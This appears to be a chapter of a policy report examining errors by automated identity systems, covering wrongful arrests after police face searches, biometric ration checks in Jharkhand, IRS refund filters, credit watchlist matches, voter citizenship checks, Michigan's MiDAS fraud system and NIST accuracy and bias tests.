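The sheriff's office replied that it was "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor" and that its detectives use every available resource. This could be true if the detectives gave more weight to the line-up than to the score, but Richardson was in the line-up only because the search had returned his name. Reason found that the line-up was the only other investigative step anyone had identified. Unless the sheriff's office has evidence that it has not disclosed, there would have been no case against him without the search.

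### What Robert Dillon's investigators knew

Richardson's investigators apparently checked little. The officer who investigated Dillon checked several facts, and according to the ACLU, most of them pointed away from Dillon.

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Instead of copying the restaurant's footage of him, an officer photographed the computer screen with a phone. The photographs showed a small face, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU believes that police used them for the facial recognition search. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and replied by email that the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

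The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not have a colleague check the result, did not mention that the image was poor, and did not say how many other candidates the software had returned or what they had scored. It makes these allegations "upon information and belief", meaning its lawyers believe them but lack direct proof. If the allegations are true, the investigating officer had only the name and the score, so he could not properly review the search, and he apparently didn't ask for more information.

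The officer phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, the officer replied that he had the mugshot and the video in front of him and was convinced. A scar that long would be easy to see in a sharp picture, but its absence may have proved little in photographs of a screen that showed the face in shadow.

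Police could have looked for better evidence of who the man was. The restaurant's manager had described him as a regular customer, so older footage might have shown him more clearly. He also seemed to have ordered online or through an app, which could have given police his account details. The ACLU believes the officer pursued neither lead.

The officer did request a search of number plate cameras. It found no trace of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. On its own this is weak evidence, because Dillon could have come in someone else's car. The manager's description is much stronger, since a man who lives five hours away is unlikely to be a regular at a fast-food restaurant. ("Five hours" is a rough driving time for 300 miles.)

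None of this changed the officer's mind or reached the judge. The warrant application included the 93 per cent match and the manager's choice of Dillon from a line-up, but left out his denial, the number plate search, his address and the manager's remark about a regular customer. The judge signed it on 1 August 2024. Deputies arrested Dillon on 26 August, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days later. (The complaint gives 69 days, which does not fit its own dates.)

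More than seven months passed between the match and the warrant application, and the file has no entries for the last six, so a lack of time does not explain this failure. The ACLU blames automation bias, which is plausible. But detectives also become attached to suspects named by an informant or a witness, and one case is not enough to tell whether a human tip would have led to a different result. The case does suggest that an instruction to "investigate further" is not enough if nobody has to explain why contrary evidence doesn't matter.

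### How a lookalike contaminates a line-up

A photo line-up should test whether police have the right person. Police show a witness a photograph of the suspect along with photographs of several fillers, people they know to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent, and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who guesses from six photographs will pick the suspect one time in six. The rest of the time the witness will pick a filler, and police will know the witness was wrong.

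A face search removes much of this protection. The software looks for the faces most similar to the culprit's in a gallery that can be enormous; Florida's shared system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Any innocent person it returns will therefore tend to look like the culprit. Police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. A witness who looks for the face closest to the one they remember will tend to pick the person the software returned.

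In Argueta and colleagues' experiment, students picked the lookalike drawn from the largest gallery 2.4 times as often as the average filler. At that rate, in a line-up with five fillers, the lookalike would receive about 32 per cent of mistaken choices (2.4 out of every 7.4), compared with 17 per cent in a fair line-up.

A witness can still reject everyone, and the students picked the lookalike in only 20 per cent of those line-ups, so the ACLU overstates the problem when it argues that the witness's choice "merely repeats" the software's match. If witnesses pick the real culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is there, picking the suspect would multiply the odds that he is guilty by 3 (0.60/0.20). With a weaker lookalike, whom the students picked in 8 per cent of line-ups, it would multiply them by 7.5. On these figures the line-up is still evidence, but much weaker than a judge who knows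 nothing about the search would assume.

The manager in Dillon's case wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had seen the real suspect several times, which should have helped her, but two months had passed and she had been busy working on the night of the incident. An officer showed her the six photographs one at a time and then all together, which let her compare them. The warrant application left out the group viewing. Police never showed the girl any photographs.

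A detective can also steer a witness directly. Police near St Louis were investigating an assault on a security guard by an attacker in a hood and a surgical mask, and software returned Christopher Gatlin as one possible match. According to Inquest, the guard remembered little and first picked another man from the line-up. The detective told him to think about his attackers' features and to cover the tops of the photographs with his hand, then accepted his answer when he switched to Gatlin. A line-up run this way no longer tests the identification, whether or not the suspect is a lookalike.

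In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests known to the ACLU, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. This share does not measure how often line-ups fail after a face search, because the known cases are mostly those in which the line-up had already failed. When a witness rejects the suspect, police may well drop the lead, and no wrongful arrest follows.

A face search match backed by an eyewitness identification is a poor basis for an arrest. After Woodruff's arrest, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a match to a line-up can taint the line-up. Gary Wells, a leading researcher on eyewitnesses, has said that a face search and an eyewitness identification together should not be enough to charge anyone.

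### The argument over warnings

Most American police forces that use face searches tell officers that a match is only an investigative lead. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls it "a strong clue, and nothing more". Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who represents Dillon, argues that these warnings have not worked.

In some cases officers disregarded requirements to investigate a match further. Police in Louisiana obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia resident, based only on a Clearview result, although their contract with the company required further research. Reid, who had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail.

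In other cases, officers followed the warning by using a line-up and still arrested the wrong person. Detroit's policy has required further investigation since September 2019, and in 2023 the detective in Woodruff's case could have believed that showing her photograph to the victim satisfied it. The ACLU makes a similar point about Jacksonville Beach, whose policy requires officers to rely on "the agency's own identity determination" but does not explain what that involves.

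Police mostly blame poor investigation. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared system, said the officer in Dillon's case was wrong to find probable cause from a search result alone. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick a detective out of his office for bringing him a case with nothing else. Fargo's interim chief told A&E that the initial investigation of Lipps "could have been more complete", and his department has since adopted a formal policy on face recognition. Jacksonville Beach police instead pointed out that prosecutors decide whether to seek a warrant.

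The two sides largely agree on the facts, and both think the officers should have looked for independent evidence, but they disagree about whether a department can count on officers to do so. Richardson's arrest weakens the police position on that question. Waters made his remark about Dillon's case in 2025, and Richardson went to jail in early 2026 after investigators in Waters's office, as far as anyone has shown, relied only on a match and a line-up. They may have thought the line-up was the additional evidence their sheriff wanted.

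But the cases don't fully support Wessler's conclusion that warnings are ineffective. When an officer heeds a warning and drops a weak lead, there is no wrongful arrest to report. West Fargo's decision not to pursue Lipps is public only because Fargo went ahead. The cases show that a warning is not sufficient, but they don't show how many arrests warnings have prevented.

Wessler prefers a ban on police use, which more than 20 American jurisdictions have adopted in some form. A ban would prevent arrests like these, but also any correct identifications the searches produce. Wrongful arrests alone cannot show which effect is larger, or whether a strict rule on independent evidence would prevent most of the harm.

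### Costs that continue after the charges end

Dropping the charges does not undo the financial damage. Dillon paid $1,500 for his bond, put up his truck title as security and hired a defence lawyer for several thousand dollars. He missed about a month of work during the crab season and fell behind on his rent. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after a false match, and he spent about $5,000 on lawyers. According to Inquest, he seriously considered a plea bargain even though a receipt placed him 30 miles from the crime. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver on his way to work the same year, and he lost his job and his car.

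Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts the cost to one innocent 38-year-old man, whom she calls Nick, at $45,000. She traces his arrest to a botched investigation by Jacksonville sheriff's officers. A court also separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered officials to expunge the case from his record, but they failed to expunge a police report.

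Records can outlast a case in other ways. Officials took nearly a year to expunge Dillon's arrest, and the county removed his mugshot from its website only after a television reporter intervened. Copies remained on other sites, where people who looked him up could learn that police had accused him of trying to lure a child. The ACLU believes his photographs are still in the gallery, which would mean future searches could return him again.

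### Why the known cases give no error rate

The ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests after false matches by June 2026. That September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police practices, put the number at at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, a summary of a Fox News report. The cases the ACLU names in its complaint do not include that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose arrest led to the Kentucky ruling.

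Cases also take a long time to become public. The complaint gives the dates of both the arrest and the first public report for six people whose cases emerged after Dillon's arrest. The gap was more than a year for three of them, including almost five years for Kimberlee Williams. Many of the wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 may therefore still be unknown.

A count of wrongful arrests may miss some mistakes, because a person who pleads guilty does not appear to have been wrongly accused. Francisco Arteaga won the right to details of the search that had identified him, but the state successfully argued that a New Jersey court could not compel New York police to provide the records. Inquest reports that he pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, although he said he was visiting relatives at the time of the robbery. He may have been guilty, but because of the plea, no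 court examined how reliable the search was.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical of all false matches. By 2024, the National Academies had found six, all involving Black people, and thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence. They could not tell how much was due to the software's higher false match rates for darker-skinned people and how much to police practice. Some later cases differ, including Dillon's, in which police were looking for a white man.

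A low number of known wrongful arrests does not show that reviewers are reliable. Clearview reported in March 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system, but comparing the 15 or 16 known wrongful arrests with that total would not show how often reviewers make mistakes. Most searches do not lead to an arrest, other systems account for many more searches, and nobody knows how many false matches investigators caught in time.

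## Identity errors in benefits, tax, credit and voting

Benefit offices, tax authorities and credit agencies keep better counts of their identity errors than police forces do. A tax authority knows how many refunds it held and how many of the claimants later proved who they were, and researchers can survey the families that a food programme is supposed to feed. These figures measure the money or rights that people lose, but they are less useful for judging human reviewers because hardly anyone has compared the same cases with and without a human check.

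### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. A dealer can steal by recording sales to customers who never came, then selling that grain elsewhere. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to put a finger on a scanner, which checks the print against Aadhaar, India's national identity database. This makes it harder for a dealer to invent a customer, but he can still give a real customer less grain than he records.

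Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with the state's cooperation. The study covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The state introduced the scanners first in 87 sub-districts, chosen at random, and temporarily kept the old system in the other 45. The researchers surveyed households in both groups and measured theft as the difference between the grain the government had sent to their shops and the grain the households had received.

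The fingerprint check did not reduce theft by itself. The average household received about as much grain as before, but the cost of collecting it, in time and money, rose by about 17 per cent. The main losers were the 23 per cent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the change. The value of their rations fell by about 10 per cent, and the share that received nothing rose by 2.8 percentage points. A 10 per cent loss for 23 per cent of households lowers the average by only 2.3 per cent, so a survey that reported only averages could easily have missed the loss.

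These households had no linked number, so there was no record to compare their fingerprints with, and no scanner could help until somebody linked one. A customer whose worn fingertips the scanner cannot read has a different problem, a false non-match, which a better scanner might prevent. Both kinds of customer may go home without food they are entitled to.

The state let shops without a working network issue grain offline, and customers whose fingerprints failed could use a one-time password sent to a registered mobile phone. The password did not help families without a registered phone. The dealer operated the machine and was best placed to help a rejected customer, but was also the person the check was meant to restrain. Easier manual exceptions would keep genuine customers from going hungry, but would also let a dishonest dealer invent customers again. The experiment did not vary these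 exceptions, so it cannot show which rule would have worked best.

Theft fell only after July 2017, when the state began using the scanners' records to decide how much grain to send. If a dealer's recorded sales implied that he still had 500 kilograms in stock, the state sent him 500 kilograms less. Some dealers no longer had that grain, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Muralidharan and his co-authors estimate that reduced theft accounted for 66 per cent of the cut in grain deliveries in areas that had only just received scanners and 78 per cent in areas that had used them for longer, with the rest coming out of families' rations. They also estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reform, and they attribute the harm mainly to how the state managed the transition.

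In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and others object that summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental evidence that biometric checks had reduced theft. They are right that the evidence on theft was not experimental. The state started adjusting deliveries everywhere at about the same time, so the estimate of reduced theft comes from comparing the periods before and after, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between random groups. The timing still makes the new delivery rule the most likely cause of the reduction. The evidence that households without a linked number lost benefits is stronger because it comes from a randomised comparison.

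### Tax refunds held on suspicion of identity theft

A thief who has someone's Social Security number can file a tax return in that person's name and collect the refund, so the IRS screens returns before it pays. It used 76 identity-theft filters in the 2025 filing season, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Each filter selects returns with characteristics of known or potential theft, and some exclude refunds below a set amount.

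The filters infer from the contents of a return that its sender may be an impostor, rather than comparing two faces or fingerprints. When they wrongly flag a return, the effect on the taxpayer is the same as that of a false non-match, because the IRS fails to recognise the person who filed it and keeps the money.

The IRS first tries to settle the doubt with data it already has. From January 2024 to November 2025 it resolved 955,000 selections this way without writing to the taxpayer. A weekly analysis also releases returns with a low probability of theft without confirming who sent them, and it released almost 634,000 over three processing years. In the remaining cases the IRS sends a letter, and the taxpayer does much of the work of correcting any error by proving their identity online, by telephone, by post or in person.

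About half of the returns the filters select are legitimate. *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024), from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, puts the share at over 61 per cent in 2021 and an expected 54 per cent in 2023. The inspector general's figure for returns processed in 2024 is 52 per cent. That year the filters stopped 2.4 million legitimate returns, or 1.4 per cent of all returns filed. As with live face recognition, the error rate looks far lower when it is calculated from all the returns screened than from only those flagged.

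The 52 per cent figure is probably too low. The filters selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025, and by the audit's cut-off dates the IRS had confirmed theft in 329,000 of them, about 4 per cent. If a little over half of the remaining selections were legitimate, more than two-fifths would be neither cleared nor confirmed as theft. Some of those cases were still open. Many of the others must have been filed by thieves, who had good reason not to reply, but genuine taxpayers who never replied are counted in the same group.

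Changing filters to catch more identity thieves can also delay more honest taxpayers' refunds. In 2024 the IRS removed an exclusion that had kept certain returns, which the published audit does not identify, out of some filters. Selections of this kind rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22 to 50 per cent. The IRS therefore held refunds on about 114,000 more legitimate returns and about 71,000 more that it had not found legitimate, a ratio of roughly three to two. Whether this was worthwhile depends on the sums at stake and on how quickly the honest taxpayers could get their money.

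### How long the money stays frozen

TIGTA found that the IRS posted a return within 13 days on average once the taxpayer had proved their identity. The auditors did not assess how long it took taxpayers to receive the letter, understand it and get through to someone, so the 13 days exclude that time. The IRS has said that refunds in false-positive cases take an average of six weeks to process. The Taxpayer Advocate considers that figure misleading because many people cannot complete the identity check for months.

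One obstacle to proving identity is reaching the IRS by telephone. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) counts 2.6 million returns suspended for suspected identity theft in the 2026 filing season, up from about 2.1 million the year before, according to Accounting Today's *After 'successful' season, new IRS problems loom*. The line for people who needed to prove their identity received 2.4 million calls, and staff answered 19 per cent of them after an average wait of 20 minutes. Some people called more than once, so the share of callers who eventually got through may be higher than 19 per cent.

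About 1.1 million taxpayers received late refunds that season, after an average of 5.5 weeks. For the full year 2025, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) counted about 3.6 million late refunds, with average waits of 7 weeks for electronic filers and 14 weeks for paper filers. Both totals include delays from every cause, such as arithmetic mistakes and missing forms, so neither measures delays from the identity filters alone. The Advocate reports that some people whose refunds the filters froze had been counting on the money for rent, groceries or medical bills.

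Actual victims of identity theft wait much longer. The Center Square reports an average wait of nearly 20 months in 2026, with more than 500,000 cases pending. The IRS argues that proving one's identity is less of a burden than having a thief's return on one's account. These figures support that argument for having a check, but they don't justify making the check hard to pass.

### Taxpayers who never answered the letter

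In late 2020 the IRS stopped sending a second letter to people whose refunds it had frozen, citing paper shortages and a surge in fraud. It now normally sends only one. If nobody answers, it presumes the claim came from a thief, keeps the refund and eventually archives the return. Many taxpayers told researchers they never received the letter. When the post office returns a letter as undeliverable, the IRS destroys it.

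Some of the taxpayers who did not answer were genuine. By October 2024 the IRS had reversed its decision on 49,510 archived returns for the 2020 tax year, once the taxpayers had proved their identity, on average 18 months after filing. Of these, 28,230 had received a refund. The median refund was $2,194, and the average was $20,974 because a few refunds were very large. Another 1.6 million returns from that year remained in the archive, with claims for about $4.8 billion.

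The Taxpayer Advocate Service tested whether a reminder would help people whose refunds were frozen. Its researchers identified about 88,000 taxpayers who were probably genuine. These people had a frozen 2020 refund, but their 2021 return had raised no suspicion, and their wages and tax withheld roughly matched their employers' records. Their median income was below $7,500, and their median refund was about $1,800. In December 2023, the researchers sent a letter offering help with the identity check to a random sample of nearly 4,000, stratified by place and income. They sent a second letter a month later. The other 84,000 or so received no offer and served as the control group.

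Just over 7 per cent of the people who received the letters proved their identity, compared with 3.1 per cent of the control group. The letters therefore led about four more people in every hundred to claim their money, three years late, and released more than $3.8 million in all. Better service might have increased the effect. Callers heard a recorded message saying that a reply could take up to four weeks, and the Advocate's staff closed some cases too early or gave wrong advice.

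More than nine in ten people in the sample still did not prove their identity, and the study does not show why. Some may have moved or given up, and some of the claims may have been fraudulent. The study does show that not responding is poor evidence of identity theft, at least in a group like this one. It is also one of the few experiments on correcting an identity error after software has made it. It tested a reminder to the taxpayer, and nobody measured how well the staff who handled the identity checks told genuine taxpayers from impostors.

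### Credit reports and a list of terrorists

The US Treasury keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. TransUnion, one of the country's three main credit agencies, sold lenders and shops an extra service that checked customers' names against the list. The software compared only first and last names, and it put an alert on a customer's credit report if the name was the same as a listed one or similar to it. TransUnion had birth dates in its files, but the software did not use them.

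According to the US Supreme Court's judgment in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, in February 2011. The dealership ran a credit check, and the report had an alert that his name matched one on the list. A salesman told him the dealership would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it in her own name.

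The salesman was the only person who reviewed the software's match before the sale was refused, and he was poorly placed to correct an error. He could see Ramirez's documents, but the match included nothing that would distinguish one man of that name from another. Selling to someone who really was on the list could also bring heavy penalties, while turning away an innocent customer would lose the dealership one sale, so even a reviewer with plenty of time might have refused.

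TransUnion could have corrected the error, but its first responses made the error hard to understand. Ramirez telephoned the next day and asked for his file, and TransUnion sent him a copy that did not contain the alert. It then informed him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match, but did not include the summary of his legal rights that had come with the file. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a holiday in Mexico.

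The company already had reason to know about the problem. In 2010 a federal appeals court had upheld a jury's verdict against it in the case of Sandra Cortez, whom its software had linked to a Colombian woman with a similar name. Cortez was born in 1944 and the other woman in 1971, so anyone could have ruled out the match by comparing their birth dates. A computer could have done the same check before any customer was embarrassed.

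Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files TransUnion had marked in the same way over about seven months in 2011. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In June 2021, more than ten years after the visit to the dealership, the Supreme Court ruled 5-4 that most of them could not sue in federal court. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to other businesses. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from an alert that nobody outside the company had seen, and compared the alert to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given each person a right to reasonable care over their own file, and that violating that right was injury enough.

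The majority's rule is a sensible way to decide who should be paid, but it is weaker as an incentive to prevent errors. The same faulty comparison marked all 8,185 files, and whether a report went out depended on who happened to apply for credit in those months. The court record gives the number of people whose reports TransUnion sent out, but not how many dealers and lenders looked further and ignored the alert, so their accuracy is unknown.

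### Voters flagged as non-citizens

American states have begun checking their voter rolls against SAVE, a federal service set up to confirm immigrants' status when they apply for benefits. Officials once needed an immigration number to look someone up. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected the service to Social Security records and let states check voters in bulk by name, birth date and Social Security number. It later allowed searches with only the number's last four digits.

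A citizen can be flagged wrongly in two ways. The software can link a voter to a stranger's record, but this should be rare if it requires the name, birth date and last four digits of the Social Security number to match. Two strangers with the same name and birth date would share those digits only about once in 10,000 times. The more likely problem is a correct link to an outdated record. An immigrant may get a Social Security number years before becoming a citizen, and the Social Security file may never show the change. This error concerns the voter's status rather than identity, like the out-of-date watchlist in Romford, so a reviewer who only rechecks names and birth dates will confirm it.

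In January 2019 Texas announced that about 95,000 registered voters might not be citizens, based on documents they had shown when they got a driving licence. Within days, officials found that about 25,000 of them had been naturalised. The state later withdrew the list and settled the lawsuits that followed.

Texas's first results from the new SAVE were much smaller. In October 2025 the Texas secretary of state announced 2,724 "potential noncitizens" among more than 18 million registered voters, about 0.015 per cent, and sent the names to the counties to investigate. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, had 97 names to check. The county's voter registrar reported that about a quarter of these people had already given proof of citizenship when they registered through the state's driving licence agency. The share of citizens on the county's list may be higher, since others may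 have had proof that the agency did not have on file. One county's results are not enough to estimate a national error rate.

Checking those licence records was a better review than rechecking the SAVE result because the records were a separate source of evidence. It also required nothing from the voters. If a county found no proof on file, it was to write to the voter, who had 30 days to show citizenship before the county cancelled the registration. A passport or naturalisation certificate was sufficient, and a voter who produced one after cancellation could be reinstated. SAVE also has a manual stage, in which federal staff search immigration files when the automatic check cannot determine someone's status.

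A letter with a deadline creates the same difficulty as the IRS's single letter. A voter who does not reply may be a non-citizen, or a citizen who has moved house or thrown the letter away, so the number of cancelled registrations is not a count of non-citizens. Timing matters more than it does for tax, because the IRS can pay a late refund with interest, but a citizen who finds proof of citizenship after an election can no longer vote in it.

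### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without people

Michigan compared decisions made by software alone with decisions that involved staff, although the software was judging fraud rather than identity. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud that treated ordinary discrepancies as deliberate lies. According to Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, it accused more than 40,000 people over two years without any human involvement and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 per cent. More than a thousand people went bankrupt, and others lost housing or jobs because of their damaged credit.

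Gilman cites an audit that found 93 per cent of the accusations wrong, a figure from an early review of about 22,000 cases. Robert Charette's 2018 account of the affair in *IEEE Spectrum* gives the results of the full re-examination, which found a lower error rate for the software and a separate rate for cases with human involvement.

| How the state made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share wrong |
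|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when people were involved, and they may well have prevented some false accusations. But Michigan did not assign the cases at random, so human review may not explain the whole difference. If staff tended to receive cases with stronger evidence of fraud, their error rate would have been lower even if they had approved everything the software suggested. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a few keystrokes. Even in the cases where people took part, the state made about 9,900 false findings of fraud.

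## Tests of better software and stricter settings

If people often accept the software's mistakes, one remedy is to buy software that makes fewer of them or to use stricter settings. The technical case for this is good, because on clear photographs the best face search software now fails less often than most human reviewers would.

### How accurate searches have become

NIST, which tests most of the leading products, reports two error rates for searches. The miss rate is how often a search for someone in the gallery fails to return that person. The false alarm rate is how often a search for someone outside the gallery returns anyone above the threshold. This rate is per search, while the false match rate is per comparison. A miss rate means little on its own, because an owner can lower the threshold until the software misses almost nobody.

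In February 2023 Idemia's software missed 0.12 per cent of matches in a gallery of 12 million mugshots (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). By early 2025 NEC had reached 0.07 per cent with a mugshot gallery of the same size (Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*). These two figures allow only a rough measure of the improvement because, as is common in trade reports, they are quoted without the false alarm rate. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives both rates for an earlier NEC algorithm, which missed 0.15 per cent of matches on one set of photographs and raised false alarms in 0.1 per cent of searches. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round of NIST's search tests.

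These rates are a great improvement on earlier results. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the search often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) shows similar progress in one-to-one comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, an old algorithm rejected 28 per cent of true pairs, while the best recent ones reject fewer than 0.2 per cent.

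Progress on the easiest photographs has since slowed. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, compared the ten best one-to-one algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed, but the error rate had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on visa and border photographs, and by a factor of more than 3 on faces turned more than 45 degrees away from the camera. Klare works for ROC, which sells face recognition software, but his comparison uses NIST's results.

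He suspects that some of the remaining mugshot "errors" are mistakes in the test data, since the best algorithms may all be giving the same supposedly wrong answer. Slides by Grother support this, showing that some of the highest similarity scores for "different" people among 12 million mugshots come from one person recorded under two identities. Other high scores come from siblings and twins. About 0.7 per cent of Americans are identical twins, so a gallery of 12 million that reflected the population would contain about 84,000 of them. Klare suggests that other information in the record may distinguish twins better than any algorithm will.

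### From mugshots to surveillance footage

Police often search with a frame from a security camera, so accuracy on mugshots is a poor guide to accuracy in their searches. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports a test closer to police use. NIST had filmed volunteers and collected television footage for a 2015 evaluation. In 2024 it ran 31 newer algorithms from 11 developers and compared their best results with the best from 2015.

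| Footage | Gallery size | False matches allowed in all the footage | Missed by the best algorithm, 2015 | Missed by the best algorithm, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television news | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

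The gains are large and exceed those made on mugshots in recent years. On the concourse, the best algorithm found 95 per cent of the people it should have while making about one false match every five hours. Television footage remained difficult because the people in it often faced away from the camera and the gallery pictures were taken in uncontrolled conditions.

But these results don't show that a police search would do as well. The largest gallery was 48,000, while police may search millions. The arena and concourse tests each used only 50 volunteers, so a few unusual faces could shift the result. The table also gives the result for the best algorithm in each setting, and NIST found that algorithms differed considerably. In a new test with cooperative subjects and a long lens, recognition was still possible at 300 metres, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

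Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project has pointed out that nobody has independently tested the software as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list. Klare, a vendor, also complains that no continuing public benchmark covers such images. An agency that buys the top-ranked product is therefore relying on a ranking based mostly on better images than its own.

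### Stricter thresholds

Setting a threshold is a policy decision as well as a technical one. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that system owners usually choose the threshold to meet a target false alarm rate, and may choose that target to limit how many candidates go to human reviewers. In that case, the number of available staff partly determines how many wanted people the system misses.

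Raising the threshold can be a good trade-off. In the earlier example, an agency ran 1,000 searches of a million-person gallery, and the software returned 475 true matches and 1,000 false ones. Suppose the agency raises the threshold so that the false match rate falls from one in a million to one in 10 million, and the software finds 90 per cent of the wanted people in the gallery instead of 95.

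| Arrangement | True matches left | False matches left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, one reviewer | 318 | 200 | 39% |
| Stricter threshold, no reviewer | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| Stricter threshold, reviewer accepts 20% of false matches | 302 | 20 | 6% |
| Stricter threshold, reviewer accepts 40% of false matches | 302 | 40 | 12% |

On these assumptions, the stricter threshold alone keeps more true matches and fewer false ones than the original threshold with a reviewer. Adding a reviewer to the stricter threshold still helps, but the last row is more realistic than the one above it, because Edakoth and colleagues found that people accept a larger share of the false matches that remain at stricter thresholds. The 40 per cent is a guess at the share they would accept here.

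The result depends on the stricter threshold losing few true matches, which is plausible for good photographs. The four algorithms in Edakoth and colleagues' study missed at most 1 per cent of true pairs at every setting tested. But a blurred still can give a true match a low score. If the stricter threshold found only 40 per cent of the wanted people in the gallery, the agency would have 200 true matches and 100 false ones. The share of wrong matches would still be lower than with the original threshold and a reviewer, but the agency would lose more than a third of its correct leads.

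None of this applies to a police search that returns a candidate list without a threshold. Better software ranks the right person higher if they are in the gallery, but if they are absent, every candidate is still the wrong person.

### Error rates that differ between groups

A single threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. NIST's December 2025 explanation of its search results by sex and region of birth describes a test in which software used visa-style photographs of about 654,000 people to search for them among 728,000 border photographs. NIST set the threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the border photographs produced a false alarm.

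The choice of algorithm matters a great deal. In NIST's results, one algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women, which would mean a false alarm in about 40 per cent of searches. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Part of the 200-fold gap came from the makeup of the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. This gave the software 3.4 times as many chances to confuse an East Asian woman with someone from her own group. NIST adjusts for this by dividing each group's false alarm rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery. By that approximation, the software was still about 60 times more likely to confuse two East Asian women than two Eastern European women.

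Age and sex can widen the gap further. In one NIST example, an algorithm's threshold was meant to produce three false matches per 100,000 one-to-one comparisons. The algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

Sharper photographs would not remove these differences. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false match rates differ between groups even with pristine images, which can happen when developers train the software on too few faces from a group. Better photography mainly reduces missed matches, such as those that occur when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong height for a tall person. In NIST's search tests, rates of missed matches differed much less between groups than rates of false matches.

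Britain's National Physical Laboratory reached a similar finding in its 2025 test of the software in the police national database. At a low threshold, the share of searches that produced a false alarm was:

| Group | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The average for Black people understates the problem for Black women, whose rate was about 25 times that of Black men. The Home Office acknowledged that in some circumstances the software was more likely to return wrong results for some groups. It said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and that in the meantime a trained user and the investigating officer had to assess every possible match. That review could remove some false matches, but Black women would still have depended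 on it far more often than white people.

National police leaders had already tried a stricter threshold. They raised it in September 2024, after earlier tests had found bias, but reversed the decision a month later when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, but these figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Forces noticed the loss of leads immediately, while the people protected by the higher threshold would never have known that it had protected them.

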